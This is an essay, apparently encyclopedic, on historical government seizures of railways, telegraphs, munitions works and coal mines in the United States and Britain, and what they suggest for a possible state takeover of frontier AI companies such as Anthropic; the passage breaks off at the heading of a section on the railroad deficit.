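# Wartime and Emergency Government Seizures of Private Industry as Precedent for AI

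## What it means for a government to seize a company

A government seizes a company when it takes possession and control of the business, usually for a limited time, while the owners keep legal title. Since 1914 democratic governments have done this to railways, telephone networks, aircraft makers, coal mines and steel mills, mostly in wartime. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Felix Frankfurter of the U.S. Supreme Court counted eleven industrial facilities that President Woodrow Wilson seized in the First World War period. EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court* puts the American total for the Second World War at more than fifty.

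People now cite these cases in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), particularly over whether a state could or should take over one of the few companies that train the most capable models. The debate intensified in 2026, when the Pentagon declared one of those companies, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk after it refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

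### Degrees of control

Seizure is one of several ways for a state to direct a private business. The mildest is the priority order, a legal command that a company fill government contracts before others. The company keeps running itself and is paid for what it delivers. Under the National Defense Act of 1916, a factory owner had to put Army orders ahead of private ones or risk losing the plant. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still gives the president a similar power to prioritize contracts.

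A seizure takes the whole operating business, including its staff and customers, whereas a requisition takes only particular goods, equipment or premises. In December 1917 the War Department requisitioned a carpet mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, so that another firm could make cartridges there, and kept it for two years. The US government's seizure of the country's railroads lasted from December 28, 1917, to March 1, 1920.

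A compulsory license requires a patent holder to let others use an invention, usually for a fee the holder did not set. The US Navy broke private radio patents during the First World War to stimulate innovation, according to Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917-2009*. Whether a license is harsher than a seizure is debatable, because the company's managers keep their positions but the company may never regain its exclusive right.

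When the state buys shares in a company, it gets votes and a claim on profits, and it may gain control. The US Treasury owned about 60 percent of General Motors after the carmaker's 2009 bankruptcy. Nationalization goes furthest, because the state acquires ownership of the business with no set date for returning it. In 1939 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, bought most of the Tennessee Electric Power Company's generating plants for about $78 million. The private company had fought the Authority in court and lost, and it stopped operating as an energy business that August.

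Writers define "nationalization" differently. Hanna, who openly sympathizes with public ownership, counts any clear shift of ownership or control, and so includes the railroads of 1917 even though the companies still owned them. The narrower usage, which reserves the word for a change of owner, is more helpful here because an owner who keeps title can expect to get the business back and can dispute its condition when it is returned.

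Seizure has often been the penalty for failing to fill a priority order. Jackson's *Youngstown* concurrence distinguishes two routes that Congress had provided for supplying the government's own needs. The government could seize a plant that failed to comply with obligatory government orders, or it could condemn facilities, taking them through a legal process and paying for them, even for temporary use. A company that fills its government orders gives the state no ground for seizure under the first route.

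A government can also build its own plants instead of seizing private ones. In *Public Factories*, Dodge and Sitaraman (2026) trace government-owned plants in America back to the Revolutionary War. Government staff ran some and private contractors ran others. During the Second World War, the government built and owned most of the new plants needed for military production. Dodge and Sitaraman advocate this approach, but their history shows that seizure was never the only way to get what the market was not supplying.

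### What a US seizure has needed

An American seizure has needed a legal authority, an order that puts a named agency in charge, and a rule for paying the owners.

Congress has normally granted the authority to seize. Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions between 1916 and 1952 on which Congress provided for the seizure of production, transport, communications or storage facilities, and it attached limits every time. Under the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, for example, the president could seize a plant only after finding that a labor disturbance had interrupted work, that the war effort would suffer unduly, and that only seizure would keep the plant going. The government then had to return the plant within 60 days of restoring its productive efficiency. Several War Department orders of 1917 and 1918, however, cited no authority more specific than the "Constitution and laws".

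The seizure order names the agency in charge, but that agency does not have to run the business itself. When the Liberty Ordnance Company of Bridgeport, Connecticut, failed to deliver 75-millimeter guns, the War Department took the plant in January 1918 and had the American Can Company operate it. A short-lived 1940 law explicitly let the Secretary of the Navy use either government personnel or private contractors to run seized plants.

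In 1917 Congress devised a way to pay owners that it used repeatedly afterwards. The president set the amount, and an owner who thought it too low could take part of the money at once, 50 percent under one naval law and 75 percent under most others, and sue for the rest. The government got the plant immediately, though the dispute over price could take years.

That argument depends on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (Vann, 2023) explains that courts usually read "just compensation" as fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, leaving out any value that comes from speculative schemes or that the government itself created. The government must pay for temporary takings too. Owners normally bear losses that merely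 follow from a taking, but the Supreme Court made an exception in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The government had taken a laundry's plant for the length of the war, so the laundry had to suspend business and its customers went elsewhere. The Court required the government to pay for the lost customers as well. The amendment also protects intangible property. In 1984 the Court held that the government takes property when it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a statutory guarantee of confidentiality.

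### The Railroad and Telegraph Act of 1862

The earliest law in Frankfurter's table of seizure statutes dates from the Civil War, but seizures began before Congress passed it. In April 1861, Southern sympathizers wrecked the railway and telegraph lines that joined Washington to the North. The Secretary of War put Thomas A. Scott, a railroad executive, in charge of the lines between Washington and Annapolis, and troops guarded the lines while crews repaired them. The order cited no legal authority, but Congress later ratified it.

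By the following winter, varied track gauges and poor connections on the Union's private railroads were slowing troop movements, and many railroad heads were charging the government exorbitant fees for displacing civilian traffic, according to Civil War Months' *The U.S. Military Railroad* (2022). President Abraham Lincoln signed an act of Congress on January 31, 1862, that let him take possession of any or all of the country's telegraph and railroad lines "when in his judgment the public safety may require it" and made no provision for an owner to object.

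The law also put all officers and employees of a seized line under military control, so even a telegraph clerk became subject to the articles of war. In districts where rebels were obstructing federal law, anyone who damaged the lines or resisted the government's use of them could face a court-martial and a death sentence. The president, with the Senate's consent, would appoint three commissioners to assess what each company was owed, but their award then went to Congress for action, so owners could not be certain of payment. The closing clause, which the U.S. Army's *General Orders, No. 10* circulated with the rest of the text, allowed the government to operate the lines only for as long as suppressing the rebellion required. In July Congress also barred the president from building railroads.

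Lincoln used the act within a month. His *Executive Order* of February 25, 1862, took military possession of every telegraph line in the United States and named two men to run the system, one to supervise messages and one to manage lines and offices. It banned unauthorized telegrams about military operations. Newspapers that printed unauthorized military news lost the use of the telegraph and could not send their papers by rail. The government wanted control over military information, and the order ended by disclaiming any wish to interfere with the companies' ordinary affairs or with private business.

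The railroads followed on May 25. Lincoln's *Executive Order* of May 28 authorized the engineer Herman Haupt to take and use all the railroads, engines and cars within a single military department, the Department of the Rappahannock in Virginia. This time, the summary of seizures that Frankfurter attached to his opinion lists interruptions to regular passenger and freight traffic. It dates the return of the railroads to August 8, 1865. The War Department treated lines captured from the Confederacy differently. It merged them into a federal system, the United States Military Railroads, and when it gave them back it refused to pay for the time it had used them out of military necessity.

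### What there is to seize in an AI laboratory

An officer with a seizure order can stand in front of a railroad's track, engines and stations. It is harder to identify what the officer would seize at a frontier AI laboratory, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models.

An AI laboratory's product begins as a very large set of numbers called model weights. In training, software runs huge quantities of text and other data through a model and adjusts these numbers little by little until the output improves. The finished weights sit in computer files, which people can copy like any others, and anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model. The laboratory's researchers and engineers choose the data, write the training code and work out what went wrong when a training run fails. A good part of the laboratory's value lies in what these people know.

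AI companies also need compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus for selling shares to the public. It owned very little computing equipment and rented most of what it used. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found capital spending of $482 million in the first half of the year, against compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. Seven contracts with partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX came to $630 billion, and Anthropic must pay 70 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic has started to buy some chips, though for data centers that other companies operate.

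An order that named only Anthropic would thus reach its weights, offices and contracts, while most of the machines it uses would belong to other companies. Other laboratories are in a different position. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of Google, which has its own data centers.

Tully counted 11,900 businesses that each brought Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, and reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Control of the company is separate from the financial stake in it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders were to hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, through a share with no economic rights. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of the directors. The business partners who invested mostly hold nonvoting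 stock. A government that seized the company would therefore take control from the founders and the trust, and would owe compensation to the investors.

### Two meanings of precedent

In law, a precedent is a ruling that later courts must follow. *Youngstown*, for example, struck down President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it, and any later president who wants to seize a company must take it into account. In ordinary speech, a precedent is a past case from which people draw practical lessons. People who say there is precedent for taking over an AI company may mean either, and the evidence for the two claims is different.

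Past seizures do not easily give a president legal power to make new ones. Truman's lawyers argued in 1952 that history supported the president. The Supreme Court's majority answered that Congress kept its exclusive authority to make laws even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without its permission. Justice Frankfurter gave history somewhat more weight. He thought a systematic, unbroken practice that Congress knew about and nobody had questioned could become a "gloss" on the president's powers. The Court had once accepted such a practice where presidents had withdrawn public land from settlement 252 times in 80 years, but Frankfurter found only three seizures comparable to Truman's, all from the second half of 1941.

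A seizure can fail as a legal precedent and still be instructive. During the Second World War, Attorney General Francis Biddle cited the Army's 1918 takeover of the gunmaker Smith & Wesson as proof that presidents have an inherent power to seize. Justice Frankfurter rejected this because the officers who took the factory had believed they were acting under a statute. The takeover is still useful for learning how a war department runs a gun factory and what the owners get at the end.

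Practical precedents have a weakness of their own, which is that no rule settles how closely the old case must resemble the new one. Hanna compiled the American takeovers to argue that the government could plausibly take over the fossil fuel industry. Others use much the same list for AI. Whether either use is sound depends on details, and the details worth asking about are the same for every case:

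- Why did the government act, and was the reason it gave the real one?
- By what authority did it act?
- Who managed the business from day to day?
- Who paid, and how much?
- How did the seizure end?
- What did it achieve?

The hardest question to answer is what a seizure achieved, because no one can know what would have happened without it. The Union's railroads moved troops and supplies under military priority for three years, but they might have done so under contract too.

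## Britain takes control of railways, munitions works and coal mines, 1914–1921

Britain declared war on Germany on August 4, 1914, and took control of its railways the same day. *Inland Transport* (Savage 1957), a British official history, counted 130 separate lines under control. The only exceptions were very small lines, the London underground and, until 1917, the Irish railways. The companies kept legal title, so this was a seizure rather than a nationalization. In 1913 the government had appointed a royal commission to reconsider its relationship with the railways, possibly including state ownership, but the war stopped the commission's work before it could report.

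### Railways under their own managers

The government took control of the railways under the Regulation of the Forces Act 1871. In an emergency, this law let a minister take possession of any railway, or only its equipment, and required the directors and staff to obey instructions. Ministers had to renew the authority every week. An 1888 act gave them a milder alternative. Like a priority order, it let them demand precedence for military trains while each company kept running its own line.

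The railway managers had pressed for the stronger law. *Britain's Railways and the State, 1908-21* (Tarran 2004) traces the scheme to a 1911 report in which six general managers considered how to feed London if an enemy closed the eastern ports. Their leader, Frank Ree, argued that the 1871 act would let the government run the whole network as one unit. Officials had worried that soldiers who knew nothing about railways would disrupt civilian traffic, and that the companies would then claim unlimited damages. Ree proposed that a committee of managers take charge and that the companies pool their receipts. The government agreed in 1912.

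The Railway Executive Committee's official chairman was a cabinet minister, the President of the Board of Trade, but Herbert Walker, general manager of the London and South Western Railway, ran it with the general managers of the other leading companies. Three weeks into the war, the minister, Walter Runciman, told Parliament that the companies still managed their own lines, subject to the committee's instructions (Hansard, 1914). Railway staff took orders through the same channels as before. The government had little choice but to leave management to the companies, because the civil service lacked the staff and experience to run a railway.

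The government paid the railways the difference between what all the controlled lines had earned after running costs in 1913 and what they earned under control. In return, it did not pay separately for carrying troops and military supplies. The American standard return of 1918 was based on a three-year average rather than a single year. Both sides in Britain expected a short war, and they amended the agreement repeatedly as the war went on. In 1916 the government promised to keep guaranteeing the 1913 earnings for two years after the war ended.

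The railways moved the army to the Channel ports efficiently in August 1914. According to Tarran, they were carrying more passengers and freight by the end of the war than in 1913, although about 30 percent of their workers had entered military service and some 700 locomotives had gone abroad. Savage found no statistics on how much traffic grew during the war.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to unified control. Before the war, a wagon that carried goods onto another company's line usually went home empty. The committee gradually pooled the companies' open wagons, about 300,000 of them by 1917, but more than a million other wagons stayed out of the pool, many privately owned and built to individual designs. A locomotive on another company's line needed an extra crew member who knew the local signals. Tarran concludes that the committee, despite its compulsory powers, achieved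 little more than the pre-war managers had.

### Who gained from the guarantee

From August 1914 to the end of 1918 the government paid the railway companies £95 million. Its own traffic would have cost about £17 million more at the fares and rates that civilians paid. The £17 million figure understates the government's gain, because the government held freight rates at their 1914 level while the railways' costs doubled. *The Railway Gazette*, a trade journal, put the gain at more than £100 million.

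Railway shareholders continued to receive their 1913 income, but inflation reduced its value each year. Ordinary stock in the London and North Western, one of the strongest companies, fell from about 124 in July 1914 to about 93 at the end of 1917. Over the same period, shares in the shipping line Cunard, which the government was slower to control, rose from 29 shillings and sixpence to 81 shillings and threepence. At company meetings in 1918, some investors accused their boards of being too patriotic.

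The frozen rates also drew traffic away from businesses that the government had not taken over. Coastal shipping companies raised their charges as their costs rose, so customers switched to rail. Savage reports that by 1918 the coastal trade had fallen to a third of its pre-war volume, which added long hauls to a rail network already short of wagons. The government did not take control of the independent canals until 1917, too late to win back the traffic they had lost.

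After the war the guarantee began to favor the companies. Military traffic fell and wages rose sharply. The railways' annual labor bill was £47 million in 1913, and the Ministry of Transport estimated it at £164 million by December 1920. Because the companies' net income was fixed, taxpayers covered the gap. They also covered the railways' losses during the coal strike of October 1920, when the transport minister, Sir Eric Geddes, estimated that the guarantee was costing an extra £2 million to £3 million a week (Hansard, 1920). In the financial year 1920–21 the government paid out £43 million instead of the expected £22 million (The Spectator, 1921).

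A government committee under Lord Colwyn reviewed the agreements in early 1921. According to The Spectator, it complained of "a lamentable lack of precision" and found that the companies had gained unforeseen advantages because control had lasted so long. Railway managers thought the state had profited at their expense. Both views had some merit, because inflation hurt shareholders during the war and the guarantee protected them from losses afterwards.

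### Munitions works and the leaving certificate

The government dealt differently with factories. A shortage of shells led it to create a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George in 1915, and the Munitions of War Act of that year let the ministry declare a private factory a "controlled establishment". The ministry did not take possession. Owners went on running their factories and selling what they made, but under rules that reached further than a priority order. (In the 1940s British ministers went further and took over aircraft firms that performed badly.)

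The rules formed a bargain between owners and workers. Owners could keep their average profit from the last two pre-war years plus one-fifth, and the state took the rest. Unions had to suspend customs that restricted output, such as reserving certain machines for skilled men, and the profit cap was meant to assure them that this sacrifice would not simply enrich the owners. Neither side could change wages without the ministry's consent.

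The act also made strikes and lockouts in munitions work illegal unless someone had reported the dispute to the Board of Trade and 21 days had passed without the board referring it for settlement. An arbitrator's award bound both sides. The ban was hard to enforce. In July 1915 the government extended it to the South Wales coalfield, where about 200,000 miners struck anyway and won most of what they wanted. Strikes continued throughout the war, according to UK Parliament's *Munitions of War Act 1915*.

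The most hated provision was section 7, which created the leaving certificate. Employers could not hire anyone who had done munitions work in the previous six weeks unless that person had a certificate showing that their last employer had agreed to let them leave. A worker whose employer refused could appeal to a local munitions tribunal, which could issue a certificate if the refusal was unreasonable. The ministry wanted to stop firms from poaching scarce skilled workers and bidding up wages. It kept extending section 7 to more workplaces, and in April 1917 it added stations that tested ships' anchors and chains (Ministry of Munitions, 1917).

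The certificates took away workers' usual way of getting a raise, threatening to leave. Skilled toolmakers, who set up the machines for everyone else, earned a fixed hourly wage, so less skilled workers who were paid for each item they finished could earn more than them as output rose. The toolmakers could not move to better-paid work without permission from their employer, who benefited from keeping them. After large engineering strikes in May 1917, government commissioners found that the certificates were one of the main grievances.

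In August 1917 UK Parliament's *Munitions of War Act 1917* (1917) gave the minister power to set pay for work on time rates, and the certificates ended on October 15. The ministry used this power to give skilled time-workers a 12.5 percent bonus, which other workers then demanded too. Six weeks after the certificates ended, a junior minister told Parliament that there had been no general disruption, though some men, especially toolroom workers, had been changing jobs, according to Hansard (1917). This was the ministry's own early assessment, and the bonus may have persuaded some men to stay, but the mass departures that the certificates were supposed to prevent did not happen.

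### Coal: control, a promise and a lockout

The government took control of the South Wales coalfield, which fueled the navy, in December 1916 after a wage dispute there, and of the rest of the coal industry in early 1917. A Coal Controller directed output and distribution while the owners' managers kept running the pits. As with the railways, the government guaranteed profits near their pre-war level and took most of any excess. It also pooled earnings across the industry, so that profitable mines helped support wages at poor ones.

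When the war ended, the owners wanted their mines back. They expected high prices once export markets reopened, according to History Today's *Black Friday, 1921*. The miners wanted a 30 percent raise, shorter hours and permanent public ownership, and they had allies in the railway and transport unions. Facing a possible joint strike in early 1919, Lloyd George, now prime minister, appointed a commission under a judge, Sir John Sankey, and promised to honor its recommendations. According to the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, he let the miners' union nominate half the members to avert the strike.

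Sankey wrote in an interim report that the existing system of ownership "stands condemned", according to a newspaper in the Papers Past archive. But in June 1919 the commission produced four separate reports. Sankey and the six members on the miners' side favored state ownership of the mines. Five owners and businessmen opposed it, and another businessman, Sir Arthur Duckham, proposed merging the pits into regional companies. All four reports recommended that the state buy the rights to royalties, which mining companies paid to the owners of the land above the coal.

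Seven of the commission's thirteen members had backed nationalizing the mines, but Lloyd George ruled it out on August 18. The government gave the commission's disagreement as its reason, according to Wikipedia's *Coal Industry Commission Act 1919*. It offered a middle course, which both the miners and the owners rejected. In the end it enacted only a few points on which most of the commissioners agreed, as the minister Austen Chamberlain told Parliament (Hansard, 1921). The commission did stave off a strike, which the Journal of Liberal History's *LLoyd George rules out nationalising the mines* suggests was arguably its purpose.

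The government had planned to keep control until the end of August 1921. Over the winter of 1920–21 the price of export coal collapsed, and the earnings pool began to run losses that the Treasury had to cover. The government brought the handover forward to March 31. Without the pool, each district's wages depended on what its own mines could earn, and the owners announced wage cuts, which were very deep in some districts. When the miners refused the new terms, the owners locked out about a million men.

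On April 15, known in the labor movement as Black Friday, the railway and transport unions called off a strike in support of the miners. In June, with the pits still closed, an MP asked the government to reconsider Sankey's advice that control should last three years from 1919. The prime minister refused, according to Hansard. The miners went back in July on lower wages. The handover had returned control to the owners and revived a conflict over wages that the state had been spending money to contain.

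### Four railways in place of about 120

The railways could not easily go back to their pre-war arrangements either. The companies had suspended the accounts between them for seven years, and none could say what its line would now earn. Wages were now set nationally, which hurt lines in farming areas that had paid less before the war. The committee had put off repairs while railway workshops made guns and shells. The managers compared the government to a tenant who had occupied a house with a business attached and now had to return both in good condition.

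In 1920 Geddes, a former railway manager, proposed to merge the companies into a few regional groups. He also wanted workers on their boards and the power to order companies to invest. *The Railway Gazette* called this nationalizing the railways without paying for them. The companies negotiated most of the new powers out of the plan. In a separate deal with the companies, the unions gave up seats on the boards in return for permanent national wage bargaining.

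The government secured the merger by offering the railway companies money. The Colwyn committee had put the state's maximum liability, mostly for overdue repairs and abnormal wear, at about £150 million. Geddes offered £60 million, or £51 million after tax, and made it part of the bill that would merge the companies, as The Spectator reported. The day before he announced the offer, the companies had voted 25 to 9 not to oppose the bill if they got amendments and a satisfactory sum. Some MPs thought the payment was far too high. According to Hansard, one moved to cut it to £10 million, arguing that the committee had found only insignificant sums to be due.

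UK Parliament's *Railways Act, 1921* (1921) settled almost every claim arising from the government's possession, which ended on August 15, 1921. The £60 million came in two equal installments:

| Share | Basis for dividing it among the companies |
|---|---|
| £24.5 million | Net receipts in 1913 |
| £25 million | Overdue maintenance at the end of 1920 |
| £10 million | Unusually large cost increases from standard wages and hours |
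| £0.5 million | Claims from companies that neither ran trains nor maintained their lines |

The act combined about 120 railway businesses into four companies. The businesses had until January 1, 1923, to agree on their own terms, after which a tribunal would set them. Shareholders received securities in the new companies. The industry returned to private ownership, but many of the companies that the government had taken over in 1914 no longer existed.

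The merger had prewar as well as wartime causes. Tarran points out that the railways already had heavy debts, rising costs and wasteful competition before 1914, and that a merger was one remedy under discussion. Seven years of government control made the old structure harder to restore, and the compensation claims gave Geddes something to bargain with.

The act set the new companies a target income close to that of 1913, but the government no longer guaranteed it. Savage found that they did not earn it in any year from 1928 to the Second World War, as industrial depression and competition from trucks and buses reduced their business. Some historians call the act a halfway step toward public ownership. Tarran disagrees, because both Geddes and the companies had supported it as an alternative to nationalization. Parliament nationalized the railways in 1947.

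## The United States takes over the railroads, 1917–1920

Britain had seized its railroads on its first day in the war. When the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, its railroad companies promised to coordinate their own work, and the government gave them almost nine months to try. On December 28, 1917, President Woodrow Wilson took possession of nearly the whole network. The government held it for 26 months, more than half of them after the fighting stopped.

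### The breakdown of 1917

William G. McAdoo, the secretary of the Treasury, ran the railroads during the first year of federal control. In his *Report to the President* (1918), he counted 2,905 railroad companies at the end of 1916, with 397,000 miles of track and 1.7 million employees. Only 185 of the companies took in $1 million or more a year, and about half existed to serve a single factory or plant.

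In April 1917 the leading railroads pledged to merge "their merely individual and competitive activities" under the direction of the Railroads' War Board, a committee of five executives. The Princeton economist Frank Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, thought the board did well with what it had. By December the railroads had moved nearly 1.9 million soldiers over a network that was mostly single track. The board cut passenger trains to free the rails for freight. It also urged shippers to load cars to 10 percent above their marked capacity and persuaded them to fill cars at least to capacity.

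The board had much less success in getting railroads to give up business. Each company still dealt with its own customers and carried their freight over its own line when it could, because sending a shipment by a less crowded rival meant losing the revenue. Pooling receipts would have prevented that loss, but the Interstate Commerce Act prohibited it, and the antitrust laws left the legality of other joint arrangements in doubt. The board asked the attorney general to promise not to prosecute. He answered that he would uphold the law for as long as it stood, according to Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*. The board did not order the eastern railroads to operate as a unit until November 24.

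By then loaded cars had backed up from the Atlantic ports. Exporters usually received payment as soon as they loaded goods onto a car, so they had little reason to wait until a ship was ready. The Army and Navy had taken many coastal vessels, which pushed more freight onto the rails. Locomotives were overdue for overhauls, and then an exceptionally severe winter blocked the port terminals.

The government's own priority tags made the jam worse. Almost any official, however junior, could get the tags, which gave a shipment precedence. At times more than 80 percent of the freight on the rails carried one, so the tags no longer helped anyone decide which car to move first. Meanwhile, the government hardly used the formal powers that Congress had given it that year. From May, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, could make rules for distributing cars, but it held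 that power in reserve. The official in charge of priorities under an August law had issued only two orders by mid-November.

According to McAdoo, the eastern lines held about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal when he took over. With so many cars standing loaded in places like New Jersey, shippers elsewhere, such as coal mines, could not get empty ones. Aldon (2018), a railroad supplier, puts the shortage in late 1917 at 158,000 cars, though this figure is less reliable than McAdoo's. The average freight car covered 29 miles a day in May 1917 and 21 in December.

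Whether this required a seizure is debatable. There was no congestion west of Chicago. In December the Interstate Commerce Commission set out two courses, according to Financial History (2024): suspend most of the antitrust laws so that the companies could operate as one, or take possession of them. Dixon thought the first might have dealt fairly well with the operating problems. He doubted that it could have dealt with money and labor. The railroads needed to borrow for new equipment just as the government was asking investors to put all their savings into war bonds, and their workers wanted raises to match rising prices. (Labor disputes were the main reason when the government seized railroads again in the 1940s.)

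The railroad companies changed their position during 1917. Daniel Willard, a railroad president, wrote a report on their voluntary cooperation that was partly meant to head off a government takeover, according to EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime*. *Railway Age* reports that by the end of the year, the War Board and railroad managers in general were asking the government to run the railroads as a single system.

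### The proclamation and the Federal Control Act

Wilson already had the legal authority to take over the railroads. The Army Appropriations Act of August 1916 let the president, in wartime and through the Secretary of War, "take possession and assume control of any system or systems of transportation." He could then use them to move troops and war material or for other purposes connected with the emergency.

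President Wilson signed the proclamation on December 26, 1917, and it took effect at noon two days later. It covered the railroads' trains, terminals, sleeping cars, grain elevators, steamships and telegraph lines. It did not cover street railways. The companies' directors and employees were to carry on as usual, in the companies' names, until McAdoo ordered otherwise.

Wilson explained the takeover in a statement included in the United States Railroad Administration's *Public Acts, Proclamations by the President* (1919). He praised the War Board but said it had lacked the authority to compensate railroads for traffic they gave up. He chose the Treasury secretary to run the railroads because he wanted the government's borrowing and the railroads' borrowing under one direction. He also pointed out that every other great power in the war had already taken control of its railroads.

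U.S. Congress (1918) settled the terms twelve weeks later in the Federal Control Act of March 21. Each year, the government would pay each company up to "its average annual railway operating income" for the three years ending June 30, 1917, an amount that became known as the standard return. Operating income meant revenue minus running costs and taxes, adjusted for rents on shared equipment and track. The Interstate Commerce Commission calculated this figure from reports the companies had already filed, and its certificate was final. The government kept any earnings above the standard return and made up any shortfall.

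Congress let the president agree on a different sum if a company's condition in those years made the formula, an average of past income, "plainly inequitable as a fair measure of just compensation." The qualifying conditions included bankruptcy, a line that had not been operating, and recent improvements that had not yet raised income, along with a general category of undeveloped or abnormal conditions.

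The act also required the government to return each railroad "in substantially as good repair and in substantially as complete equipment" as when it took control. The government could charge the company for improvements that were not properly a war cost.

Federal control could last through the war and for up to 21 months after the president proclaimed that the peace treaty had been ratified. The Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, so the 21 months never began. The president could also return the railroads at any time. A closing section declared that the act was emergency legislation and did not commit Congress to any future policy on railroad ownership.

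A company that disliked its offer could decline to sign a contract, take up to 90 percent of the estimated payment, and argue over the rest before a board of referees and then the Court of Claims. The companies and the government negotiated for so long that the final standard contract appeared only in late October 1918, less than three weeks before the armistice. By the end of federal control, 161 large railroads had signed contracts totaling $812.5 million a year, while another 57 large railroads and terminal companies had not signed. Including the companies without contracts, the yearly rent came to about $945 million.

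Many people thought this was far too generous. Dixon judged it fair, because 1915 had been a very poor year for the railroads and 1916 the best in their history. The British method of guaranteeing the last full year's income would have cost almost exactly the same. But some companies fared badly under the average. The Southern Railway had spent heavily on improvements that began to pay only after the government took over, and it refused to sign. It was one of the few railroads that consistently earned its standard return under federal control.

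The companies also wanted the right to sue for customers they lost when the government sent traffic over other lines. McAdoo refused, on the advice that Congress had meant the standard return to cover such losses. On this point the companies fared worse than the laundry owner in a 1949 case, in which the Supreme Court required the government to pay for lost customers.

### How McAdoo ran the railroads

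McAdoo stayed on as Treasury secretary and took no salary for running the railroads. He divided the country into seven regions, each under an experienced railroad executive, such as A. H. Smith of the New York Central in the Eastern region. McAdoo thought that no one could serve both the government and a railroad company, so the regional directors, and the federal managers who ran individual lines under them, had to give up their company positions and become government employees. In Britain, the general managers had directed the network without leaving their companies.

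He often made a railroad's president its federal manager, though he sometimes preferred a subordinate whose loyalty seemed more certain. Below that level, the companies' working organizations stayed as they were. Dixon pointed out to people impatient with federal operation that largely the same men ran the railroads before, during and after it.

A permit system did the most to clear the ports. Until then, when a terminal filled up, the railroad refused further freight, and the jam moved back along the line. Under the new system, a railroad could not accept freight for the crowded ports unless the shipper had a permit, and the government issued permits only if the receiver could unload the cars without delay. Roads to the Great War (2024) likewise concludes that the remedy was to control shipments at their point of origin. The War Board was starting a similar plan when Wilson took over the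 railroads. The permits worked because the government could refuse freight from any shipper on any line, an authority the board had never had.

McAdoo also pooled what the companies had kept apart:

- **Terminals.** The Pennsylvania Railroad's New York station was opened to the trains of two other companies. In Chicago, where competition had led as many as 19 railroads to serve one plant or district, managers tried to deliver each load with as little switching between lines as possible.
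- **Routes.** Managers could ignore the route a shipper had chosen and send freight by a faster one.
- **Passenger trains.** The government cut about 67 million train-miles a year, a little over 10 percent of the total. Passengers kept coming anyway, and travel rose 8 percent in 1918.
- **Cars.** Any railroad could use any car, and the nearest available shop repaired it.

Pooling the cars left fewer of them on their owners' tracks. The share fell from about half in normal times to a little over a quarter after a year of federal control. Many of the coal cars that the eastern lines needed were in the West, while boxcars needed for western grain were in the East. The railroads also found it hard to maintain cars that seldom returned to their own lines.

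The government ordered 1,930 locomotives and 100,000 freight cars to standard designs. It replaced some 2,000 styles of freight car with 12, and chose six types of locomotive, each in two weights. Factories could build these faster, and repair shops needed fewer spare parts. Standard cars made sense because cars traveled all over the country, but locomotives rarely left their own line, and engineers complained that a standard engine might not suit a particular railroad's hills, bridges or fuel. The railroad companies objected most to the cars, because the government assigned cars to them and expected them to pay wartime prices.

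Wages rose quickly. On the advice of a commission, McAdoo gave the lowest-paid workers 43 percent more than they had earned at the end of 1915, with smaller raises for workers earning more, up to a ceiling of $250 a month. He also added an eight-hour basic day, although the commission had advised against adopting one during the war, and ordered equal pay for women and for Black employees doing the same work as white men. Companies could no longer refuse to hire union members, and unions spread to lines that had kept them out.

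To pay for this, McAdoo raised freight rates by 25 percent in June 1918 and set a minimum passenger fare of three cents a mile. Private railroads had spent years in hearings trying to get smaller increases. Under the Federal Control Act, the president filed the new rates, and the Interstate Commerce Commission could review them only after they were in force.

### Traffic under federal control

The worst of the winter came after the takeover. On January 17, 1918, the government announced that factories in the eastern states would close for four days to free coal for waiting ships. The average freight car covered only 18 miles a day that month. By June it covered almost 27, and in September McAdoo reported that the eastern lines no longer held more loaded cars than normal. McAdoo was describing his own work, and freight always moves better in summer, but the January figure was well below the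 usual winter level, so the recovery was more than seasonal.

The annual figures Dixon collected are less dramatic. In the first three rows of the table, 1916 equals 100, and some of the 1919 figures are estimates.

| | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight traffic (tons times miles) | 100 | 108.3 | 111.2 | 100.2 |
| Passenger traffic (passengers times miles) | 100 | 113.8 | 122.9 | 133.6 |
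| Hours worked by employees | 100 | 104.2 | 108.7 | 98.8 |
| Average load per freight car (tons) | – | 27.0 | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Average distance per freight car per day (miles) | – | 26.1 | 24.9 | 23.1 |

The government's achievement was getting war freight to the ports in an order that ships could handle, which total ton-miles do not measure. It did not get dramatically more work out of the railroads. Freight traffic grew by 8 percent in 1917, mostly under the War Board, and by less than 3 percent more in 1918. Cars carried heavier loads under federal control but traveled less far each day, and the War Board had already begun the campaign for heavier loads.

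Dixon considered 1918 a success on the whole. He was less happy with 1919, when Walker D. Hines, who had been McAdoo's deputy, had replaced McAdoo as director general. Everyone expected the railroads to go back to their owners, so Hines could not make long-term plans. Able executives left for their old companies. Shippers and passengers wanted their old services restored, and the arrangements for sharing facilities disappeared one by one.

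### The deficit

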